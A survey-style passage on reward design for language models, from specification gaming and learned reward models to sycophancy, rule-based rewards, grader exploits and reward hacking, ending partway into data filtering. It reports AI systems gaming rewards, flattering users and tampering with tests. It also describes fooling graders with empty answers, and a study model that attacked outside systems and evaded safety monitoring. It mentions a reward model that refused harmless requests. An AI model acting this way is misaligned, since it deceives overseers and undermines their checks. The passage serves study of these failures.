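Since 2025, researchers have increasingly used language models to propose architectures. These models can write new operations as code instead of choosing from a fixed list, so people no longer have to specify the search space so tightly.

In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used their system, ASI-Arch, to search for linear attention architectures. Standard attention lets a language model look back at every earlier word, so its memory use grows with the length of the text. Linear attention uses a fixed amount of memory instead. ASI-Arch ran 1,773 experiments and found 105 architectures that set a new state of the art. The best one's gain over DeltaNet, a human design, was nearly three times that of Mamba2, another human design.

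About 6% of the experiments therefore produced a record. Judging how much the agents' reasoning contributed would require comparing this with how many records random changes to the same starting design would produce in the same computing time. Li and Talwalkar's comparison showed that random search can account for a large share of the gains credited to a search method. Xu and colleagues did analyse what different parts of their system contributed, which many earlier papers on architecture search had neglected.

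*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) argues that linear attention suits automated search because human designs leave many combinations for agents to try. These designs differ mainly in what the memory stores, how the model revises it and how the model retrieves information from it, and each new design usually changes only one or two of these.

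Gradient-based search is also still in use. *DASH* (2026) applies a DARTS-style method to language models that mix different kinds of attention, and finishes a search in minutes on a single GPU. The paper concludes that developers should search for such mixtures directly instead of designing them by hand.

*LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (2026) uses the language model as only one tool within a conventional search. One result is a small image classifier with 0.63 million weights, printed as a configuration file. An engineer can see from the file that the first layer has 16 filters of 3 by 3 pixels, but would have to change that number and retrain the network to find out whether it needs them. Zoph and Le tested their skip connections this way in 2016.

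## From written rewards to reward models learned from human judgments

Zoph and Le trained their controller with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score, or reward, for the results, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that scored well. Their reward was the cube of a network's accuracy. This is a written reward, meaning one that people specify as a formula or program. For many tasks, developers can at best write a reward for something that usually accompanies success, and a program trained hard on that reward tends to find ways to score well without succeeding.

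### Written rewards that missed the goal

In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat racing game in which players earn points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course (*Faulty reward functions in the wild*, 2016). The program found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit the same three targets every time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20% more than human players. The researchers had included the game in an internal benchmark and had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race.

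*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) drew on a collection of about 60 such cases. In one, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and the reward was the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down instead of stacking it. Anyone who has seen this can find the fault in the formula. It should also require that the red block's top face be above its bottom face, and that its bottom face line up with the top of the blue block.

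Sometimes the fault is outside the reward formula. A simulated robot that was supposed to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground because of a bug in the simulator. *Defining and characterizing reward gaming* mentions an evolved circuit that picked up radio signals from nearby computers instead of producing its own. Rereading the reward formula would not have revealed either problem. Krakovna and colleagues think the assumptions that fail in such cases are often details that never occurred to the designer.

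These cases show that people can read a reward and still fail to foresee its loopholes. We can't tell from them how often this happens, because developers who notice a loophole in time close it and have nothing to report. *Defining and characterizing reward gaming* proves a mathematical limit. It calls a pair of rewards unhackable if raising one can never lower the other. If a system may behave in any way, including at random, two rewards that rank behaviours differently are unhackable only when one of them gives every behaviour the same score. The proof applies to both written and learned rewards.

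### Scores learned from comparisons

OpenAI suggested human feedback as one way to fix the boat's behaviour. It also warned that a reward involving a neural network might have "unnatural" regions of high reward that don't match any reasonable goal.

A reward model is a network that learns from human judgments to score behaviour, and then supplies the reward. People usually compare two examples instead of marking each one, because they find it easier to be consistent that way. The reward model gives each example a score, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference into a probability:

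P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

This is the same S-shaped sigmoid that Google's engineers fit to their ranking signals. If reply A scores 2 and reply B scores 1, the formula gives a 73% probability that a person will choose A. The training loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual choice. It is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. Gradient descent raises the score of the chosen reply and lowers the score of the other. The size of this adjustment is proportional to 0.27 if the person chose A and 0.73 if they chose B, so less probable choices change the network more.

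Developers then train a language model to write replies that score well. They usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

objective = average score − λ × KL

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model gives replies A and B equally often, and λ is 0.5. If training raises A's share to 90%, KL is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37.

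| Share of reply A | Average score | KL | Score after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.50 | 0 | 1.50 |
| 90% | 1.90 | 0.37 | 1.72 |
| 99% | 1.99 | 0.64 | 1.67 |

Without the penalty, the model would eventually give only reply A. With it, the best share for reply A is about 88%, which allows for the possibility that the reward model is wrong about B.

### A backflip and an endless game of Pong

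Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied this idea to simulated robots and Atari games. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and chose the better one. The team averaged the scores of several networks and assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time.

On eight robot tasks, training with 700 human judgments produced nearly the same performance as training with the written reward, although it was less stable. A one-legged robot also learned to do backflips, a task for which it is unclear how to write a reward formula. This took 900 judgments and less than an hour.

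The researchers also reported a failure of their method. When they collected all the judgments at the start of training, the program that played Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves over and over. As the program improved, its play no longer resembled the clips that people had judged, so the reward model captured only part of the true reward. The remedy was to keep collecting judgments during training, which didn't require anyone to work out what the network's weights meant.

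Fresh judgments don't help if the people giving them are mistaken. Krakovna and colleagues describe another example from the same research, in which a simulated hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Instead, it hovered between the camera and the ball, and the evaluators thought it was holding the ball. More judgments from the same camera angle would probably have reinforced the mistake.

### How much optimisation is too much

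If training continues for long enough against an imperfect reward, the score may keep rising while real quality falls, which is called overoptimisation. Measuring it directly would take a very large number of human judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced people with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on 90% of the labels. Finally, they optimised answers against a proxy and scored them with the gold model.

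Their simplest method was best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. The divergence from the starting model is then KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of KL, the average gold score closely followed

R = d(α − βd)

Here α describes the early gain and β how fast the proxy's errors eat into it. The slope of this curve is α − 2βd, which is zero at d = α/(2β). The gold score peaks there, at a height of α²/(4β). (One caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but by the paper's own formula that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) With invented values of 1.2 for α and 0.3 for β, the peak is at d = 2:

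| Answers to choose from (n) | KL | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 1.00 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.20 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 1.14 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.79 |

A developer who has fitted α and β to the early part of such a curve can predict where to stop. Gao and colleagues tested this by choosing the formula using values of n up to 1,000 before running the experiment up to 60,000. The formula still predicted the results well. Because α and β also changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, the team could estimate the peak for other sizes. None of the published cases of written rewards included such a forecast.

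For reinforcement learning, the best formula was R = d(α − β ln d). In this setup, the KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given distance and only had the same effect as stopping early. The team suspected that this result depends heavily on training settings. The formula also suggests that k rounds of fresh judgments would add βd ln k to the final score, under assumptions the team had not tested.

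The curve predicts how much average quality will fall but not which answers will be bad. In one example from the paper, the riddle was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a confused sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a definition of a pothole, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55, so even the gold model rated it above the sponge. The experiment measures the distance between two reward models, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out any gap between the judgments and what people really want.

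### What later experiments changed

Some newer methods, called direct alignment algorithms, train the language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model, but overoptimisation still occurs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula used for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods well, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), overoptimisation can begin before the first pass through the training data is complete.

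A language model's size seems to affect how much it overoptimises, but the evidence is thin. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that a model with 6.9 billion weights overoptimised less than one with 1 billion under direct alignment. Size made little difference in Gao and colleagues' experiment, but they tried only two sizes.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far to optimise for a given amount of data. In their mathematical model, the largest possible gain grows roughly as √(min(ln M, K)), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL. Developers should therefore let K grow with the logarithm of M. Collecting 300,000 comparisons instead of 600 raises √(ln M) from 2.5 to 3.6, so 500 times as much data increases the largest possible gain by only about 40%. The formula fitted experiments with a 70-billion-weight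 gold model very well, although a plain logarithm fitted about equally well for the smallest proxy. Aouad and colleagues did not test the formula with human judgments, or by training a language model instead of choosing among answers it had already written.

### Longer answers

Several teams had noticed that models wrote longer answers after training on human judgments. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the improvement from this training was due to length alone. On WebGPT, a set of questions with human-judged answers, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or parts of words).

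Comparing answers of similar length before and after training helps separate length from quality. Suppose short answers score 0 and long ones score 1, both before and after training, and the share of long answers rises from 20% to 90%. The average score rises from 0.2 to 0.9, although answers of the same length score no better than before. On WebGPT, only 2% of the gain in reward remained when answers of similar length were compared. On two other datasets, 27% and 53% remained.

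The team then replaced the reward model with a written reward that measured only how close an answer was to a target length. Models trained this way beat the starting model in 56% of WebGPT comparisons, against 58% with the learned reward. Language models judged the comparisons and may themselves favour long answers. But the models trained on the length formula wrote answers averaging only 118 tokens, so length can't fully explain the result. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty kept the models from lengthening answers by repeating text, and so encouraged more descriptive answers.

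The cause turned out to be mostly in the reward models. People had chosen the longer WebGPT answer only 55.7% of the time, yet the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. An obvious repair is to remove comparisons from the data until longer and shorter answers win equally often:

| Dataset | Correlation with length | After balancing | Accuracy | After balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
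| WebGPT (questions) | 0.72 | −0.13 | 61.5% | 52.6% |
| Stack (technical questions) | 0.55 | −0.09 | 70% | 61.9% |
| RLCD (conversations) | 0.67 | 0.62 | 80% | 73.1% |

Accuracy here is the share of comparisons in which the reward model scored the preferred answer higher. On WebGPT, balancing removed the bias but also nearly everything else the reward model had learned. On Stack, balancing led to a language model that wrote shorter answers and beat the standard one 57% of the time. On the conversations, it barely reduced the bias. Singhal and colleagues tried several other fixes, including changes to the training procedure, but none worked on all three datasets.

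### Agreement instead of accuracy

Sycophancy is the tendency of an assistant to seek people's approval in unwanted ways, for example by agreeing with their mistakes. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra suggested that training on human judgments might produce answers that appeal to evaluators but are wrong. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

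To see whether human judgments were responsible, the team used 23 features to describe 15,000 pairs of answers and fitted a simple model to people's choices. Agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of those choices. But no single feature changed an answer's probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favoured truthful answers.

The researchers next tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that also explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions they still scored lower 45% of the time. The test was severe because the researchers had used another reward model to help pick each sycophantic answer from 4,096 candidates. Human raters also became less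 reliable on hard misconceptions, so collecting more judgments from non-experts might not fix the problem.

The researchers partly fixed the problem by putting a request for truthful answers at the start of every conversation that the reward model scored, which led to less sycophantic choices. Optimising against the unmodified reward model increased some kinds of sycophancy and reduced others, and some sycophancy was already present before reinforcement learning began.

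The causes are still unsettled. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) calls the earlier evidence mostly observational, because that evidence doesn't separate the effect of the learned reward from that of the training algorithm. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined three collections of human comparisons and found that people favoured agreement most strongly in many cases where agreement was appropriate. Removing every sign of agreement from the data would therefore make assistants worse.

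### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

Among other changes, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. For example, suppose the main reward gives honest criticism 0.9 and flattery 0.5, while users' ratings give them 0.3 and 0.8. Criticism scores higher on the main reward alone. If developers add the two rewards together, flattery scores higher, 1.3 to 1.2, even though the main reward's scores haven't changed.

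Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but its release checks did not test for it. It trusted the positive numbers over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

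By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap. On Monday, four days after the rollout started, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the incident, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

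In the longer account, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release checks and to let problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality block a launch, even when user tests look good. It also planned to invite volunteers to try some updates early, and to announce small changes along with their known limitations. OpenAI could recover quickly because it still had the old model. Restoring that model fixed the problem but didn't show how much each change had contributed to it.

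### A style reward and a lot of goblins

A stranger failure took much longer to trace. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), users complained in November 2025 that the new GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar in conversation. When OpenAI investigated, a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to check those too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%, which didn't seem alarming at the time.

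Mentions of the creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated again. ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, an option at the time, produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI compared training outputs that mentioned the creatures with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. The reward for the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

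OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy personality was on, but mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI attributes this to the training carrying over to other conversations. Developers also reuse some of a model's outputs as training examples, which would have reinforced the habit. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the training examples for GPT-5.5. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

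OpenAI dropped the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so it had the same problem. OpenAI added an instruction to suppress the goblins in Codex, its programming assistant. The company published its explanation about five months after first measuring the problem. OpenAI doesn't say whether the style reward came from a network trained on human judgments or from another kind of grader, so this may not strictly be a reward model failure.

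### Turning a reward model into a rubric

OpenAI researchers have also tried to find such preferences by approximating a reward model with rubrics, which are marking schemes in ordinary English. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write the rubrics. A second language model used each rubric to choose between pairs of answers, and training favoured the rubrics that led to choices closest to the reward model's.

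They applied this to two reward models, one trained on the judgments of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and the other on the judgments of experts in OpenAI's policies. The rubric for ordinary users ranked concrete results above accuracy and described them as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". It also favoured accepting the user's premise and answering in a confident, affirming tone. The expert rubric gave more weight to accuracy and following instructions.

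A developer could read the first rubric before training and add a test for flattery. But rubrics for the ordinary users' reward model agreed with it on only about 76% of new pairs, so they could easily miss other unwanted preferences. Sodhi and colleagues also say it is unclear whether deleting a bad criterion from a rubric would reliably produce a better-behaved model.

### Foresight and repair under the two kinds of reward

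Researchers anticipated the broad failures of reward models well. OpenAI warned of false peaks in learned rewards in 2016, Cotra described something like sycophancy in 2021, and Sharma and colleagues measured it 18 months before the GPT-4o update. The boat's designers had a simpler task but didn't predict the circling, even though they could have worked out from the scoring rules alone that three reappearing targets were worth more than a finished race. OpenAI had nothing it could easily read that would have predicted the goblins.

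A clearer advantage of written rewards is that their failures are easier to diagnose. A few seconds of video and the scoring rule explain the boat's behavior, whereas explaining the preference for long answers took a series of controlled experiments. The goblin case was easier to diagnose than it would have been with a single combined reward model, because OpenAI used several separate reward signals and could compare their scores on the same outputs, much as Google's engineers compare two pages signal by signal.

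Neither kind of reward has as clear an advantage when it needs repair. Developers can add a missing condition to a formula, but they still have to retrain and look for the next loophole. With a reward model, they can collect new judgments, as Christiano and colleagues did for Pong, or rebalance the old ones and lose some accuracy. With either kind, it is hard to remove a behavior that has already spread into the training data.

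Most of the written rewards that failed were in games and simulations, while reward models shaped open-ended conversations with hundreds of millions of people. Christiano et al. and Singhal et al. tried both kinds of reward on the same tasks and often found similar performance, but neither team recorded how long it took to find or fix a fault.

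## The return to rules and automatic checks as rewards

Reward models let developers train behaviour that nobody could write a formula for. But a short program can check the answers to many mathematics and programming problems, and developers have largely gone back to hand-written rewards for these. For other tasks, many developers now use criteria in plain English and have a language model judge whether a reply meets them.

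### DeepSeek-R1's two checks

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a first version of the model, to reason using only rewards from hand-written rules. The first reward was for correct answers. In mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a marked place, such as a box, and a program compared it with the known solution. In programming, the model's code had to pass a set of tests. The second reward, which had equal weight, was for putting its reasoning between two tags.

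Suppose each check is worth one point and the model writes four answers to one question:

| Answer | Correct | Right format | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1.41 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |

The advantage is the reward minus the group's average (1 here), divided by the group's standard deviation (0.71). Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. DeepSeek used groups of 16 answers. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

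DeepSeek gave two reasons for avoiding reward models in this training. It had observed that "neural reward models are susceptible to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning", meaning that a model can score well by exploiting a flaw in the reward. Retraining reward models would also have taken a lot of computing power and complicated the process. Neither reason concerns whether people can read the reward.

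R1-Zero tended to mix Chinese and English in its reasoning. For the final model, R1, DeepSeek added another hand-written reward, equal to the share of words in the target language. This kept the language consistent but slightly lowered programming performance.

DeepSeek still used reward models for general conversation. It trained one on 66,000 pairs of answers to judge helpfulness, and another on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. In the last stage of training, it used preference-based rewards for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because more steps risked reward hacking. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model's results in programming contests got worse.

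### Written rules and a trained grader

A simple program can't tell whether a refusal is polite. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI split this job between people and a model. The Decoder's *Rule-Based Rewards* reports that OpenAI had used the method since GPT-4's launch, so the method is older than DeepSeek-R1.

People write propositions, such as "the reply contains a short apology", and rules for which combinations are best. A language model, the grader, estimates the probability that each proposition is true of a reply. The result is then added to the score of an ordinary reward model that learned only from judgments of helpfulness:

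total = reward model's score + Σ (weight × probability that the proposition is true)

Here are two invented replies to a request for criminal advice, which the assistant should refuse briefly:

| | Weight | Brief refusal | Refusal with a lecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a short apology | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Declines the request | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Criticises the user | −2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| **Weighted sum** | | **2.7** | **0.3** |
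| Reward model's score | | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| **Total** | | **3.2** | **1.3** |

People wrote the propositions in the first column. The probabilities and the reward model's score come from trained networks. A fitting procedure sets the weights so that the totals rank replies as the written rules require.

If the assistant lectures users anyway, developers can check which of these numbers is wrong. If the grader assigns only a 0.2 probability that the lecture criticises the user, developers rewrite the grader's instructions. If the probability is right but the weight is too small, they refit the weights. They can also add a missing proposition. For example, some human annotators had preferred replies that gave a US suicide hotline, which does not help people in other countries. A new proposition could penalise such replies.

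### What a repair took

Mu and colleagues also trained a model on human safety judgments, but the first version refused every harmless request in their tests. Only a third of the harmless requests in the training data came with an example of a bad refusal, so the reward model scored refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. The team noticed this only after a full training run. They replaced one answer to each harmless request with a refusal from a list of about 50, then trained again.

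The written rules needed much less human data. Mu and colleagues labelled 518 replies to test and improve the grader's instructions. Fitting the weights took a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category were enough for a low error rate. They say that correcting mistakes this way is much faster than collecting new human data, but they don't report how long the corrections took.

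Human evaluators compared the resulting models:

| Safety training | Replies without unsafe content | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness only) | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human judgments | 100% | 84.7% |
| Written rules and a grader | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The rules gave the best balance, although training on human judgments produced the safest model. With only 518 human-labelled examples, training on human judgments did slightly worse than the rules on both measures, but different people had labelled the two sets.

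The method depends on a good grader. The smallest grader judged 44% of the propositions correctly, and the largest judged 94%. Mu and colleagues also expect rules to be harder to write for subjective tasks, such as judging an essay.

### Rubrics written by language models

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a separate rubric for each question. In one version, the reward is the total weight of the criteria an answer meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria. If a rubric has an essential criterion with weight 1.0, an important one with 0.7 and an optional one with 0.3, an answer that misses only the important one scores 1.3/2.0 = 0.65.

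People can read these criteria, but language models wrote most of them, with 7 to 20 for each question based on a reference answer. A set of 20,000 medical questions therefore has at least 140,000 criteria, more than a team is likely to check by hand.

The researchers tested the trained models on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with marking schemes by doctors:

| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
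|---|---|
| A grader's overall mark | 23.9% |
| A grader's overall mark, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubrics written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubrics written by people | 34.8% |

In all three rubric results, the grader read the whole rubric and chose one overall mark. This worked better than adding up the criteria with fixed weights. Gunjal and colleagues note that the weighted sum is easier to interpret, and they leave the choice between the two methods to developers. With the overall mark, a developer can still read the criteria but can't see how much each one contributed.

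### Legibility, cost and accuracy as motives

OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* mainly argues that the method avoids collecting extensive human data. OpenAI's research paper on the method adds finer control and easier updates, which do depend on legibility, because developers must understand a rule to edit it sensibly. DeepSeek wanted a reward that would withstand long training and save computing power. These explanations support the view that developers valued legible rewards, but they don't show that they would have accepted worse results to get them.

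Learned graders are sometimes more accurate than rules. A simple rule may reject "0.5" when the expected answer is "1/2". *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that rule-based checkers often rejected correct answers, especially from stronger models. Language model graders made fewer mistakes on fixed sets of answers but were easier to exploit during training. The paper recommends using rules where they are reliable and combining them with language model graders elsewhere. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a study in which using automatic checks for closed problems and rubrics for open questions worked better than using either alone.

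### Graders that accepted empty answers

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered a serious flaw in language-model graders when a training run collapsed. The answers of the model being trained had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens and consisted of phrases such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". The grader marked these answers as correct even though it had the right answer to compare them with.

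The team then tried ten empty answers on several graders. These are the shares that each grader accepted on one collection of questions:

| Grader | A blank space | "Thought process:" | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 76.8% | 73.0% | 66.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 49.7% | 67.0% | 51.4% |
| GPT-4o | 9.4% | 28.9% | 10.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.7% |

Asking graders to reason step by step, or taking a majority vote, did not reliably help. Adding training data worked, and it did not require the researchers to work out why the grader had accepted empty answers. They took 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled them wrong, and added them to 160,000 existing examples. On a second collection of questions, this cut the grader's acceptance of "Thought process:" from 10.9% to 2.0% and of a blank space from 11.5% to 0.1%, without reducing its agreement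 with GPT-4o.

Graders also make mistakes on ordinary answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites a language model grader that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones on a standard mathematics test.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predicted which of a grader's flaws a model will exploit, something a list of the flaws doesn't show. They multiplied how often the model produces an empty answer by how often the grader accepts it. Suppose a training step has 256 answers. If the model writes "{" in 2% of them and the grader accepts it 40% of the time, "{" earns about two rewards per step. If "Solution" appears in 0.3% and the grader accepts it 90% of the time, it earns about 0.7 rewards per step, so the model should exploit "{" first.

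The model exploited an empty answer in 12 of the 36 main training runs. In each of those 12 runs, the first empty answer it exploited was the one with the highest product. Choosing by the grader's acceptance rate alone would have identified that answer in only 6. All 12 runs used hard questions, where an accepted empty answer is often the only answer in its group to earn a reward and therefore gets a large advantage.

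Developers could make this forecast before training, when loopholes are easiest to patch. However, patching one loophole may just lead the model to exploit another. When Lyu and colleagues blocked one pattern with a written rule, their method correctly predicted which pattern the model would exploit first instead in three of four runs. The team had planted the patterns in the model's earlier training. Without planting, only 19 of 174,760 answers matched any of them, and the control runs showed no exploitation.

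Rubrics can reward the wrong thing even when the grader applies them correctly. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which a grader with the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions, while graders without it preferred the original model on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric's weight was for things an answer should include, so the model learned to write longer answers with more claims. Because the rubric was legible, anyone who added up the weights could have seen the imbalance before training.

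To make rubrics harder to exploit, *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes randomly selected criteria at each training step. Removing 30% to 50% of them worked best and barely reduced the score on the full rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faulty rubrics before training.

### Passing the tests without solving the task

A program that passes every test may still not do what its user wanted. *SpecBench* (2026) gave coding agents a set of visible tests and withheld others that combined the same features as a real user would. All the leading agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap between their pass rates on the visible and hidden tests grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size.

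Such a gap may include honest mistakes. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) removed this ambiguity by using coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating. Leading models often cheated, and stronger ones generally did so more. According to *Reward Hacking*, a digest of Anthropic's published results, Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, and on 20.0% when told not to. Both rates were the lowest among the models compared.

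In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) describes noticing cheating while reading transcripts to build new training tasks. In a follow-up with 20 hard tasks, nearly every model looked for an existing solution instead of working one out, even though Gui had removed any that the models could find. Gui suspects the models learned this in training environments that leaked answers, but did not test that explanation.

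Rates of reward hacking vary widely between tests. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), they ranged across models from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for R1-Zero. R1-Zero learned to reason from rule-based rewards alone, but the models differ in too many other ways to attribute its higher rate to the rewards. A model with a rate of 0% may still cheat elsewhere, since *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found that a model's cheating in one setting did not predict its behaviour in another.

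### Cheating that spread to other misconduct

In one experiment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a model from OpenAI's o3-mini family learned to tamper with its tests, and the grader failed to detect the tampering. By the end of training, the model cheated about 80% of the time. It had also become more deceptive on separate tasks, while a comparison model had become less deceptive.

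In November 2025 Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also misbehaved in unrelated tests. Its researchers had given the models information about ways to cheat, then trained them on tasks where those methods worked.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with openly available models. Most of the models learned to cheat, but the wider misconduct was uneven. In four runs where models had learned about the cheats from invented documents, the overall misconduct rate was 5.7% to 12.8%. Most of the misconduct came from one test, in which the models framed a colleague 15% to 65% of the time. In the run with the highest rate, the increase was not clearly significant, because a comparison model that couldn't cheat had also got slightly worse.

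The team also found that a penalty for drifting from the starting model could make cheating harder to diagnose. Some models trained with it still cheated, but their written reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem.

In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained a large Anthropic model on 80 of the company's training environments that they knew to be exploitable. In simulations, the model then attacked outside systems to obtain answers, tampered with its own reward and tried to get around safety monitoring. Before this training, it had never made an unauthorised attack. It still behaved well in tests without a visible grader, so ordinary safety tests could easily have missed the problem. The result shows what could happen without Anthropic's usual precautions, not how its released models behave.

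To reduce the risk, they recommend trying to break training environments before use and monitoring transcripts during training. They also suggest inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that a particular cheat is allowed, so that it is less likely to learn to misbehave in general. They expect reward hacking to become harder to eliminate as models improve.

In September 2026 Anthropic reviewed real incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems during security tests. Its pre-release checks had not indicated misconduct this severe, and it could not find a single root cause. One contributing fault, biased reasoning, had become less common in newer models, which Anthropic tentatively attributes to updated training environments. It has since added tests for these behaviours, including a misconfigured security exercise that models can't solve within the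 rules.

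## Data filters: from hand-written rules to trained classifiers

Before a language model is trained with rewards, it learns to write from an enormous amount of text. Much of this text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and a lot of it is menus, error messages or gibberish, so developers use a data filter to decide which pages to keep. A bad filter is harder to notice than a bad reward, which eventually shows in the model's behavior. The filter mostly leaves gaps in the training data, and these are easy to miss unless someone looks through the rejected pages.

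### C4's rules and its word list

The best-known set of hand-written rules produced C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) lists them:

| Applies to | Rule |
|---|---|
| Lines | Keep a line only if it ends in a full stop, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark |
| Lines | Keep a line only if it has at least three words |
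| Lines | Remove a line that contains the word "Javascript" |
| Pages | Remove a page with fewer than five sentences |
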